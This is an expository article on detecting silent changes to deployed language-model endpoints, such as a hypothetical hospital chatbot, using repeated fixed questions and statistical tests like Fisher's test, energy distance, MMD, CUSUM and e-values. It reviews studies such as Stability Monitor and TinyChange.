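# Monitoring deployed AI systems with fixed question sets when no reference answers exist

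## Deployed AI systems, missing reference answers and fixed question sets

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring how it behaves once people have started to use it. Before release, developers usually test a system on questions with known answers. After release, most of the questions it receives have no such answers to check against. One remedy is to ask the system the same list of questions repeatedly and compare the new answers with the old ones. This comparison doesn't require knowing the right answers, which makes the method attractive but is also the source of most of its limits.

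A hypothetical hospital lets patients ask a chatbot about their medicines, their wounds and whether they should come in. A vendor hosts the model, and the hospital's software reaches it through an endpoint, an address that accepts a question and returns an answer. The vendor can replace the model and software behind the endpoint without changing its name. In March a group of nurses tries the chatbot and the hospital accepts it. In June the vendor installs a new version without telling anyone. When a patient reported a swollen calf after an operation, the March version urged care the same day. The June version recommends rest and fluids for the same complaint, and no error message appears.

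Hospital staff can see what goes into a black-box language model and what comes out, but they cannot inspect its internals or reliably detect a silent change of version, as Harada (2026) points out in *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare*. Conventional software monitoring does not help much, because it tracks response times, errors and availability, and a system can stay available and return technically valid responses while their quality falls. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of silent failure in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*.

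Nor is the June update far-fetched. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, cite a study that put radiology examination questions to OpenAI's language model GPT-4 and repeated them several months later. The model chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. (Some of that may be ordinary randomness, since a language model can answer one question in two ways on the same afternoon.)

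Few operators seem to monitor their AI systems after deployment. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Evidence about monitoring tools is also limited. Of the 78 sources in which Naveed and colleagues found a monitoring approach or tool, nine evaluated it in live production and 45 offered no formal evaluation.

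### Why reference answers are missing

A reference answer is one that the people responsible for a system accept as correct and could score its outputs against. Much of the literature calls this "ground truth". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of good reference answers among the barriers to checking whether a deployed system still works as intended.

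Sometimes reference answers exist but arrive late. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical systems in one healthcare organisation and recorded how long the outcomes took to arrive. The lag was 24 to 72 hours for a model that predicts transfer to intensive care, 3 to 14 days for sepsis, 7 to 30 days for adverse outcomes after a scan, and 2 to 8 weeks for a confirmed diagnosis. A faulty diagnostic system could therefore run for up to eight weeks before its first errors were confirmed.

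Those systems at least predicted events that hospitals record anyway. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, add scarce resources and ethical concerns to the list of obstacles. An ethical concern arises, for instance, when only an invasive test would show whether a patient the model cleared was healthy. They also note that a model can alter the outcome it predicts. If a doctor responds to a sepsis alarm and treatment prevents the sepsis, the record lists the alarm as a mistake, so the model looks less accurate when staff respond well. The accepted answer may also be doubtful, in which case agreement with it is weak evidence that the model is right.

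The chatbot is harder to score than any of these. A patient who gets poor advice and stays at home leaves no record to score against. Clinicians could read transcripts, but their time is expensive and they could read only a sample. They would also have to decide what counts as a correct reply when many different replies would be acceptable. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, judge health answers on accuracy, safety and usefulness. A reply can be accurate yet dangerous, or accurate and safe yet too hard for the patient to follow, and no single stored answer captures these differences. The operator could use a judge model, a language model that grades or compares another system's answers. But somebody would first have to check the judge model against human opinion, which again requires accepted answers.

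### What can move

"Drift" is the general word for any movement over time, and it is a slippery one, because three quite different things can move.

The system, the cases it receives and the correct answers can all change after deployment. The system includes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the prompt with its standing instructions, the retrieval step that fetches documents for the model to draw on, and the serving software that runs it all. Case shift is a change in the patients, images or requests that reach the system while the system itself stays the same. For example, a new maternity ward may open and the chatbot may start to receive questions it rarely got before. The correct answers can change when a health authority revises a guideline and advice that was sound becomes wrong.

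Statisticians divide the last two more finely. In Guan and colleagues' terms, covariate shift is a change in the inputs (a model trained on elderly patients now serves younger ones), label shift is a change in how common each outcome is (an outbreak), and concept shift is a change in which outcome goes with which input (the new guideline). Covariate shift and label shift are both kinds of case shift.

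A little notation shows why the distinction matters. Let P(x, t) be the share of requests at time t that pose case x. Let S(a | x, t) be the probability that the system returns answer a to that case, and R(a | x, t) the probability that a counts as correct. The system's accuracy at time t is then

A(t) = Σₓ P(x, t) · Σₐ S(a | x, t) · R(a | x, t)

and a movement in P, S or R can lower it. (A model that alters the outcomes it predicts complicates the formula, because R then depends on what the system answered.) A fixed question set is a stored list of questions, with wording and settings held constant, that an operator puts to a system repeatedly. It replaces P with a list that stays the same, and it leaves R out altogether. What remains is S, and only for the stored questions. The answers recorded when the hospital accepted the system form the baseline, and the operator compares later answers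 with them.

| What moves | Example in the hospital | Does the fixed question set hold it constant? | Can the set reveal the movement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | The vendor replaces the model, or a colleague edits the prompt | No | Yes, where it affects answers to the stored questions |
| The cases | A new ward brings different patients | Yes | No |
| The correct answers | A guideline changes | No, but the comparison never uses them | No |

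If the guideline changes and the chatbot does not, every answer still matches the baseline, so the monitoring shows no change even though the advice is now wrong. If the vendor updates the chatbot to follow the new guideline, the comparison raises an alert about an improvement. Change and degradation therefore need separate definitions. A change is a difference in the distribution of a system's answers to the same questions, for better or worse. A degradation is a change that makes the answers worse for the system's purpose. A false alarm is an alert raised when what the operator is watching for has not happened, so the same alert can be correct for an operator watching for change and false for one watching for degradation.

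A fixed question set can completely miss a decline in a deployed system's performance if the model itself has not changed. Kopanitsa studied four systems whose models and decision thresholds stayed the same. For one that predicted which inpatients would deteriorate, the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a patient who has the outcome above one who does not, fell from 0.82 at validation to 0.78 after the first six months of use. Its calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.71, where 1 is ideal and a lower value means that the predicted risks are too extreme. Across the four systems, worsening calibration was more closely associated with missing and late input data than with changes in the patient population. If the hospital had stored a few hundred complete patient records and run the unchanged model on them every month, the model should have returned the same scores each time, despite the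 decline.

Even when the system does change, whether the questions detect it depends largely on where they enter. If the hospital sends them straight to the vendor's endpoint, bypassing its own prompt and document store, the answers will not reveal errors in either. Questions typed into the chatbot as a patient would type them pass through every layer, but the staff can no longer tell from a difference in the answers which layer caused it.

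### Two uses of fixed questions

Fixed questions can be used for monitoring in two ways that are easy to confuse. An operator can put stored questions to the system, such as asking a chatbot the same question about a swollen calf every Monday. Alternatively, a person or judge model can answer the same questions about every new case or output, such as whether the reply told the patient when to seek urgent care. With stored questions, the input stays the same, so a lasting difference in the answers points to a change in the system. When the questions are about live cases, the inputs vary, and a fall in the share of "yes" answers may come from a change in the system or in the patients. However, this second method covers real use, including cases that nobody thought to store.

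PACS-AI, an open platform for running imaging AI in hospitals, offers a near example of asking questions about live cases. According to *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026), readers can rate any output, and a negative rating opens a fixed questionnaire about the reason. Because only negative ratings open the questionnaire, it collects reasons for dissatisfaction and cannot by itself give a rate across all cases.

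With stored questions, an operator can compare the wording of the answers and, on some endpoints, their log probabilities. A log probability is the logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to a possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The operator can also check a system's consistency, which is agreement among its answers to repeated, reworded or logically linked questions.

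A scored benchmark may contain the same questions as a stored question set, but it also has an answer key. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues describe closed-question benchmarks as tests with pre-defined, definitive answers. Such tests yield a score, whereas a comparison with the baseline yields only a degree of difference. However, the score can rise without any gain in medical reasoning if the training data contains test questions.

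Review of live traffic examines what real users send and receive. Guan and colleagues formalise a version for settings without reference answers, in which the operator compares the distribution of recent outputs with that of an earlier period and flags a shift when the divergence passes a threshold. In the notation above, the distribution of live outputs is Σₓ P(x, t) · S(a | x, t), so a change in either the cases or the system can trigger the flag. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a simulation with two hospital sites, tracked input data, AI predictions and agreement between human readers and the AI, also without continuous labelling. Such methods can detect case shift, which stored questions cannot. However, Andersen and colleagues consider the link between these indirect signals and actual performance highly unpredictable, so staff may not know whether a shift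 calls for action. A hospital with the resources for both methods would benefit from using them together, because a shift in live outputs while stored questions return their usual answers suggests that the patients have changed.

### The precedent of laboratory controls and phantoms

Hospitals already check their instruments in a similar way. Laboratory staff run control material, a stable specimen with an established value, through the analyser alongside patients' samples. Radiology departments scan a phantom, an object of known composition and dimensions, in place of a patient. Harada proposes checking patient-facing language models with a small panel of forced-choice questions that staff rerun on a schedule and after every update. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues liken monitoring both to quality control of imaging equipment and to the periodic review of a clinician's practice. A phantom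 corresponds to a stored question, while a practice review corresponds to asking the same questions about live cases, because it looks at the clinician's actual patients.

The logic of testing a scanner with a phantom also applies to testing a chatbot. A scanner that mismeasures its phantom needs attention, even if nobody yet knows what is wrong with that day's patients. Staff learn from repeated runs how much an instrument's readings normally vary, set limits accordingly, and investigate when a reading falls outside them.

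The analogy with laboratory controls fails where reference answers are concerned, because the laboratory knows what the control material should read, whereas a fixed question set provides only a baseline. If the March chatbot was already wrong about swollen calves, it will pass every week by repeating the mistake. The analogy is also weak on coverage, the extent to which the questions represent what the system meets in use. An analyser measures potassium by one process, so a control with a high concentration is good evidence about other high samples. A chatbot's answer about calves gives little evidence about its answer on insulin. Finally, running control material doesn't change the analyser, but a vendor who logs customers' queries could train the next version of the chatbot on them, which would make the stored questions the least representative of all.

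### Early work on shifting APIs

Systematic study of this problem began with commercial machine-learning APIs, which are paid services that label recordings, text or images. In *Did the Model Change?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021) ran twelve standard datasets through services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others in spring 2020 and again in spring 2021. Accuracy changed by more than 1% in 12 of 36 combinations of service and dataset, sometimes downwards. The accuracy of IBM's speech service fell by 7% on a set of spoken digits, partly because it labelled more fours as "five". The data were the same both times, so only the services could have changed. Drift detectors at the time examined the statistics of the inputs, so they could not have detected these changes. These figures are historical and don't show how often vendors change their models today.

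That study scored the services against labelled data. Its successor, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *HAPI*, found shifts in more than 60% of 63 combinations and also used a measure that needs no labels. Prediction overlap is the share of inputs for which a service returns the same prediction on two dates:

PO(t₁, t₂) = (number of inputs x in D with f(x, t₁) = f(x, t₂)) / |D|

where D is the dataset and f(x, t) the prediction for x at time t. On another set of spoken digits, IBM's accuracy rose by 4% between 2020 and 2021 while 20.6% of its predictions changed. If the rise is in percentage points, simple arithmetic allows up to 8.3% of the recordings to have gone from right to wrong behind that improvement. An operator without labels would have seen only the 20.6%, and would not have known that accuracy had gone up.

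In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou applied the same approach to ChatGPT, where overlap is harder to interpret. A speech classifier picks one label from a short list and normally picks the same one when given the same recording twice. A language model usually draws its words at random from a probability distribution, so the overlap between exact texts can fall well below 1 even when nothing behind the endpoint has changed.

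## Testing whether the answers have changed

One answer from March and one from June cannot show whether a vendor has replaced the model, because the same model might have produced both. An operator learns more by asking each stored question many times and comparing the spread of answers with the spread at baseline. Let S₀(a | x) and S₁(a | x) be the answer probabilities S(a | x, t) at baseline and now. The system has changed if

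S₁(a | x) ≠ S₀(a | x) for at least one stored question x and one answer a.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) puts the problem in essentially this form for hosted language models. The operator can't observe S₀ or S₁ directly and has only a sample from each, perhaps twenty answers from March and twenty from June. Two samples from the same distribution nearly always differ a little. A statistical test therefore starts from the null hypothesis that S₀ and S₁ are the same and calculates the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. The power of a test is the probability that it raises an alert when the distributions differ.

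### Why the same question gets different answers

The temperature setting controls how randomly a language model chooses each token. At temperature T, the serving software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If "yes" has a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1 at temperature 1, then at temperature 0.5 "yes" has a probability of 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token.

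Answers at temperature 0 often vary between runs, even though they should repeat exactly. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines, 2025) traces this to how servers batch requests. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and it may split its sums differently when the batch is larger or smaller. A patient's question can therefore get slightly different token probabilities depending on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one is chosen.

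He put the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". He then replaced the calculation routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports similar results for the serving software SGLang. Over 50 trials, its normal mode produced as many as 18 different outputs in one test, while its deterministic mode produced only one output in each test. Repeatable output takes longer to generate, however. In a separate trial on a smaller model, 1,000 requests that normally took 26 seconds took 42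 with an improved version of his routines. The vendor decides whether to accept the slower speed, and if it doesn't, the hospital has to accept the variation.

### One question, worked by hand

Suppose the hospital asks its chatbot whether a patient with a swollen calf after an operation needs same-day care, and allows only "yes" or "no" as an answer. The chatbot answered "yes" 18 times in 20 at baseline and now does so 11 times in 20.

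If nothing has changed, the dates on the answers are arbitrary, and the forty answers form one pool of 29 "yes" and 11 "no". Splitting them by date is then like shuffling forty cards and dealing two piles of twenty. There are 2,311,801,440 ways to place the eleven "no" cards among the forty positions, and 35,775,480 of them put two or fewer in the first pile, a probability of 0.0155. Getting two or fewer in the second pile is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.031. This is Fisher's exact test, a simple example of a permutation test, which assesses a difference by reshuffling the data.

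A p-value of 0.031 falls below the customary threshold of 0.05. But if the hospital has 100 stored questions and nothing has changed, we would expect about three of them to produce a result at least this extreme by chance. (With yes/no answers the number is somewhat lower, because the p-values can take only certain values.) The calf question's low p-value is therefore weak evidence of a change if a staff member picked the question out by scanning the whole list.

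The hospital could require stronger evidence of a change for each question. The usual method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of questions, which here gives 0.0005. This controls false alarms but makes the test quite insensitive. The number of "yes" answers to the calf question would have to fall from 18 to 6 before the test flagged a change.

A larger baseline makes a change much easier to detect. If thousands of stored answers had established the original share of "yes" as 90%, the chance of 11 or fewer "yes" answers in 20 would be about 0.00006, and the calf question would pass even the strict threshold. The hospital can only collect those answers while the March version is still running, because nobody can sample from S₀ after the vendor replaces it.

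### Adding up the distances

Correcting the threshold still means testing each question separately, and a new model may well change many answers slightly. In that case, it is better to measure the distance between the old and new answers to each question, add up the distances and test only the total.

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, use the energy distance. They first turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar pieces of text near each other. If X₁, X₂, … are the embedded baseline answers to question x and Y₁, Y₂, … the current ones, then

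E(x) = 2 · mean‖Xᵢ − Yⱼ‖ − mean‖Xᵢ − Xⱼ‖ − mean‖Yᵢ − Yⱼ‖

where ‖ ‖ is the ordinary distance between two points and the last two means run over pairs of different answers. The formula compares the distance between the samples with the distances inside them. If both samples come from one distribution, an answer from March lies as far from a June answer as from another March answer, and the terms cancel on average. (The estimate can dip slightly below zero by chance.) Under mild conditions the true energy distance is zero only when the two distributions of embeddings match.

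For example, if "yes" to the calf question is coded as 0 and "no" as 1, two answers that disagree are one unit apart. Answers disagree in 46% of pairs with one answer from March and one from June, 19% of pairs from March alone, and 52% of pairs from June alone. The energy distance is then 2 × 0.46 − 0.19 − 0.52 = 0.21.

On its own, 0.21 means nothing, since nobody knows in advance how large the total would be without a change. The permutation test supplies the comparison:

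1. Compute E(x) for every question and add the results to get the observed total.
2. For each question, pool the baseline and current answers and split them at random into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute the total again from the reshuffled groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 1,000.
5. Take as the p-value the share of reshuffled totals that equal or exceed the observed one.

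Because the test uses a single total, it gives one p-value for the whole list and needs no correction for the number of questions. It can also be much more sensitive than testing each question separately. Suppose the share of "yes" answers falls from 90% to 80% on each of 100 questions. With twenty answers on each side, a typical question goes from 18 "yes" answers to 16, which is too small a change to detect from that question alone (Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.66). But the true distances add up to about 2, while the reshuffled totals have a standard deviation of only about 0.36, so the summed test would almost certainly detect the change.

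The total can hide a large change on one question. If the calf answers move from 90% to 55% and the other 99 questions stay at 90%, the total rises by about 0.25, which is no more than its ordinary fluctuation. This is a problem for a hospital that cares more about the calf question than about most of the others. It is sensible to name a few critical questions before monitoring starts and test them separately.

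Another option is to test every question and then combine the p-values in a way that gives most weight to the smallest. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, do this with the Cauchy combination test when they check whether a reseller is supplying the model it advertises. In the version with equal weights, J questions with p-values p₁ to p_J give

T = (1/J) · Σ tan[(0.5 − pⱼ)π], with a combined p-value of about 0.5 − arctan(T)/π.

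If the calf question has a p-value of 0.031 and the other 99 questions have p-values of 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.47, which rightly gives little evidence of a change. If the calf question had a p-value of 0.00001, the combined p-value would be about 0.001, even with the other 99 still at 0.5. Miao and colleagues ask models to pick from short lists of letters, numbers or colours. With five such questions and 250 requests per audit, they report high detection rates across 240 pairings of an advertised model with a substitute. They also found that different instructions or settings could trigger the test when the model had not changed, so a rejection does not identify the cause.

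### Comparing longer answers

Gao and colleagues use a close relative of the energy distance, the maximum mean discrepancy or MMD. It works with similarities instead of distances. A kernel k is a function that scores how alike two answers are, and for one question

MMD(x) = mean k(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) + mean k(Yᵢ, Yⱼ) − 2 · mean k(Xᵢ, Yⱼ).

The simplest kernel scores 1 if two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. For the calf question it gives 0.81 + 0.48 − 2 × 0.54 = 0.21, the same number as before. *AgentProv* (2026) applies this kernel to closed lists of options, where enough samples will reveal any difference in how often the system picks each one. The kernel is nearly useless for free text because two long replies from the same model are almost never identical, so in a small sample all three means are close to zero.

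Gao and colleagues therefore chose a kernel based on the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, so two answers can be partly alike. They sample questions and answers from both versions and average the MMD over the questions. To get a p-value, they repeatedly draw pairs of samples from the reference model alone and count how often the MMD between the two samples is at least as large as the observed one. A hospital whose vendor has already replaced the March version cannot draw more samples from it, but it can permute the pooled answers instead. Gao and colleagues tried permutation on two models and found similar power.

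The Hamming kernel measures only how often each token appears at each position, so it can miss changes in how tokens are combined. Suppose that half the baseline answers are "call today" and half are "rest tomorrow", and that the new version gives "call tomorrow" and "rest today" equally often. Each word is as common at each position as before, so the Hamming MMD is zero, even though every answer is different. Gao and colleagues acknowledge and accept this limitation because the changes they wanted to detect rarely rearrange words in this way.

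The main simulation used 25 prompts, each asking a model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia in one of five languages, and an average of ten 50-token completions per prompt from each version. The altered versions carried a watermark or had been quantized, which means their weights were stored at lower precision to make them cheaper to run. Set to a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4%. The actual false-alarm rate, measured by comparing models with themselves, was between 4% and 7%. Power rose when the number of prompts and the number of samples increased in proportion. Enlarging the reference sample without collecting more new answers raised power only slightly.

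Gao and colleagues also used Wikipedia continuations to test a model they had trained further on programming examples. The test detected the change more than half the time after only 42 training steps. Stored questions can apparently reveal an update aimed at something they do not cover, at least when the training adjusts all the weights.

Power varied widely between models around this median. The power to detect 8-bit quantization was 100% for Llama-3 70B but 8% for Llama-3.1 8B, hardly better than the false-alarm rate. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the power to detect quantization in smaller models likewise stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%. The same paper found large distances between copies of one model on different hosts, which matters most when the baseline comes from another provider. Gao and colleagues used such a baseline when they compared 31 commercial endpoints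 with Meta's published weights and flagged 11 in summer 2024. A hospital that compares an endpoint with earlier results from the same endpoint has this problem only if the vendor moves the model to other machines.

### Testing every hour

All of this describes a single test. A hospital that repeats it every hour runs 8,760 tests a year. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a system that never changes will produce about 438 false alarms a year. That averages more than one a day, and staff who receive that many will soon stop reading them. The chance of at least one on any given day would be 71% if the tests were independent, but they all use the same stored baseline. An unrepresentative baseline can produce false alarms for weeks, while a lucky one produces hardly any.

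A much stricter threshold would reduce the number of false alarms, but it would also discard useful evidence. For example, it could ignore a p-value of 0.03 that recurs for ten hours in a row, which is much stronger evidence of a change than a single such result. The better remedies combine evidence over time, and they differ mainly in how they do this.

Control limits, which laboratories use for their instruments, can be applied to each new distance between current and earlier answers separately. The operator records the distance over a stable period, computes its mean and standard deviation, and raises an alert when a new value lies too far above the mean. If the distances followed a normal distribution, an upper limit of three standard deviations would give about 12 false alarms a year with hourly tests. Real distances often have a longer upper tail, which would make false alarms more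 frequent. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used a running mean and standard deviation in a similar way to monitor the log probabilities of 189 endpoints every hour. A running mean adapts to each endpoint, but it also adapts to a slow decline, which can then go undetected.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is better at finding small, lasting shifts. Let d(t) be the distance at hour t, measured in standard deviations above its usual mean. The operator subtracts an allowance k, adds the result to a running score and never lets the score fall below zero:

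C(t) = max(0, C(t − 1) + d(t) − k), with an alert when C(t) exceeds h.

During stable periods, the allowance repeatedly returns the score to zero. If k is 0.5, h is 5 and a change raises the average distance by one standard deviation, the score climbs by about 0.5 an hour and reaches the threshold after roughly ten hours. The three-standard-deviation limit would take about 44 hours on average to detect the same shift, with a similar number of false alarms.

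The settings for CUSUM depend on assumptions about how the distances vary. E-values, a more recent approach, need fewer assumptions and guarantee a limit on the probability of a false alarm. The method is to bet against the null hypothesis, here that the system has not changed, under rules that allow no expected profit if the hypothesis is true. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses this method. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1, stakes it on each new batch of answers and carries the result forward. If the system has not changed, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, a result known as Ville's inequality. An operator who raises an alert at a wealth of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often anyone checks.

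*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) places such a bet in one of its tests by multiplying likelihood ratios. Suppose the hospital knows from a large baseline that the chatbot says "yes" to the calf question 90% of the time, and bets that the share has fallen to 70%. Each "yes" multiplies the wealth by 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, and each "no" multiplies it by 0.3/0.1, or 3. If the share is still 90%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 3 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the share has dropped to 55%, the wealth typically passes 20 after about nine answers.

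Wealth also shrinks during a long stable period, because the bettor keeps losing on a system that has not changed. After 100 stable answers the hospital in this example would typically have about a hundred-thousandth of its stake left, and it would have to win all of that back before a real change could trigger an alert. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, describe a way round this. The bettor starts a new game with a fresh stake of 1 at every step, and the monitor tracks the total wealth:

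M(t) = (1 + M(t − 1)) · (1 + λ(t) · r(t)), starting from M(0) = 0,

where λ(t) is the fraction that the bettor stakes and r(t) the return, which must average zero or less while nothing has changed. A variant of CUSUM tracks the largest of these games instead of their sum.

If the operator raises an alert when M(t) reaches 1/α, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α steps, which is a different guarantee from Ville's. A hospital that tests hourly and will tolerate one false alarm a year sets the threshold at 8,760. In practice the bettor has to estimate the pre-change average from a sample, so Zhou and colleagues prove the guarantee for their version only in the limit of a large sample. In their experiments, 30 baseline observations were enough to control false alarms well. They designed the method for live text and images and did not study repeated questions, though the same calculation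 should work for a sequence of distances.

Richter and colleagues add a tolerance for small changes, which a hospital may want more than extra speed. Their test compares scores, such as how toxic each reply is, and divides every win by a factor that depends on the tolerance, so the bettor gains nothing on average from a difference smaller than the tolerance. With the tolerance set to zero, they tried the test on models whose safety behaviour they had deliberately trained away. It detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples, with a false-alarm rate below 5%.

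### Stability Monitor

Leshin and colleagues combined most of these elements in Stability Monitor, a service that monitors public language-model endpoints. Three of the four authors work at Project VAIL, which runs it, so the results below come from people with an interest in the product.

Stability Monitor sends each endpoint the same set of prompts several times, 800 short requests in all, and the collected answers form a fingerprint. It keeps only the first token of each answer and converts it into an embedding. It sums the energy distances between the new fingerprint and the baseline across all prompts, and a permutation test on the sum gives a p-value. The service uses e-value methods to accumulate evidence from successive p-values. When the evidence passes a threshold, the service records a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline. Collecting a fingerprint usually takes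 less than ten minutes, and the service normally produces one every few hours.

To validate the method, Leshin and colleagues ran models on their own endpoint, took a fingerprint every hour and made one change at a time without adjusting the monitor.

| Kind of change | Example | Fingerprints until the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Model version | Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | 1 |
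| Serving software | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
| Quantization | Qwen2.5-14B from 16-bit to 8-bit weights | 1 |
| Temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

No single fingerprint gave convincing evidence of the temperature change. Accumulating evidence across fingerprints triggered an alert, but only after 18 of them, or 14,400 requests, which would take three days at one fingerprint every four hours. Gao and colleagues had found temperature changes easy to detect, but they tested much larger ones, from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5.

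Leshin and colleagues saw no false alarms in these trials, but they made each change after only a few fingerprints. A monitor that raises a false alarm once a month would probably raise none in that time.

Results were less clear on live endpoints. In November 2025 the service compared several providers of the same open-weight model, Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct. The endpoint run by Moonshot, which created the model, showed no changes, while nearly every fingerprint at DeepInfra triggered a change event. DeepInfra is unlikely to have replaced the model every few hours. Leshin and colleagues point out that providers may spread requests over different machines and software, which makes it hard to distinguish an endpoint that has changed from one that is always somewhat unstable. An operator in DeepInfra's position would need a baseline that covers the usual mixture of machines and software, with answers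 from busy and quiet hours, before an alert could mean much.

Over two days in late November, fingerprints from the same provider also resembled each other more than they resembled those from other providers, so a fingerprint could identify the host as well as the model.

One alert has outside confirmation. In December 2025, Stability Monitor reported a change at the provider Parasail, whose staff said they had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The alert was correct by the definition of change used here, but the switch may have made no difference that a user would notice. Finding out whether the answers got worse requires a separate test.

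Relying on the first token keeps the service cheap, since each request can stop after a few tokens, but it misses differences later in the answer. If the March chatbot answered the calf question with "I'm sorry to hear that. Please come in today" and the June version says "I'm sorry to hear that. Rest and drink plenty of fluids", the first tokens are identical. The service may well detect the update anyway, because a change of model will probably alter the first token for some prompt in a large set, but it will not show that this advice changed. A hospital can reduce the problem by writing questions that force the decision into the first word, as in the yes/no version of the calf question. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) goes further and searches each endpoint for "border inputs", prompts on which two first tokens are nearly tied.

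## Comparing the signals that reveal a change

Stability Monitor compares the text of short answers, but an operator could also track other signals, such as the log probabilities of the first token, the letter chosen in a multiple-choice question or numbers from inside the model. A signal is any quantity that an operator computes repeatedly to try to detect changes in the system. Some signals react to tiny changes without showing whether those changes matter to patients, while others are easier to interpret but cost far more. It is therefore better to compare signals on several criteria than to look for a single best one.

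Sensitivity is the smallest change that a signal reliably reveals. The false-alarm rate is the share of tests that raise an alert when nothing has changed, and the delay is the time between a change and the alert. Cost covers the requests and any human work. Access is what the vendor has to expose, which may be text alone, log probabilities or the model's internals. A signal tracks harm if a larger movement means worse answers, not just different ones.

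Lowering the alert threshold makes a signal more sensitive but causes more false alarms. The ROC AUC summarises this trade-off over all thresholds as the chance that the signal is higher when a model is compared with a changed version than when it is compared with itself. It is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one.

A signal with a high AUC can still perform poorly at the strict thresholds that hourly testing needs. Suppose the signal is normally distributed with the same spread whether or not the model has changed. With an AUC of 0.915 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the operator would catch only about one change in eight.

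### One letter in, one token out

The cheapest signal comes from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. To apply it, the hospital would take these steps:

1. Send the letter "x" to the endpoint, ask for one token of output, and request the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates for that token. Endpoints that offer them return between 5 and 20.
2. Repeat the request until there are, say, ten responses from each date.
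3. List every token that appears in any response. Where a response leaves one out, fill in the lowest log probability in that response, since the missing value cannot be higher.
4. Average each token's log probability over the responses from each date.
5. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens.
6. Run a permutation test on the result to get a p-value.

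If āⱼ is the average for token j at baseline, b̄ⱼ the average now and m the number of tokens, step 5 gives

S = (1/m) · Σⱼ |āⱼ − b̄ⱼ|.

Suppose three tokens have average log probabilities of −0.50, −1.20 and −2.60 at baseline and −0.53, −1.14 and −2.66 now. The differences are 0.03, 0.06 and 0.06, so S, their mean, is 0.05. The first difference corresponds to a fall in the token's probability from 0.607 to 0.589. An operator who could only count how often that token appeared would need roughly 12,000 answers from each date for an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Ten responses with log probabilities may be enough, provided the values vary little between identical requests. They vary somewhat, for the same reasons that answers at temperature 0 do, so the method averages them and needs a statistical test.

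A single-letter prompt can reveal a change in a medical chatbot because fine-tuning (further training on new examples) and quantization typically alter all of a model's weights, and so affect its response to almost any prompt. The researchers tried 16 prompts of up to 33 tokens, and the longest improved the AUC by only about 1% over the letter "x".

### The TinyChange comparison

A fair comparison of signals requires models that have changed by a known amount. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* introduced TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered variants of a model. Some variants receive between 1 and 512 steps of fine-tuning on real conversations, while others have a fraction of their weights removed or random noise added to the weights. The experiments used five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, giving 290 variants in all. They compared each original with itself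 1,000 times and each variant with its original 1,000 times, with ten responses per prompt on each side.

| Signal | What the operator sends | AUC (95% interval) | Yearly cost of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of the first token | The letter "x" | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on algebra questions | 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 prompts with 50-token answers | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

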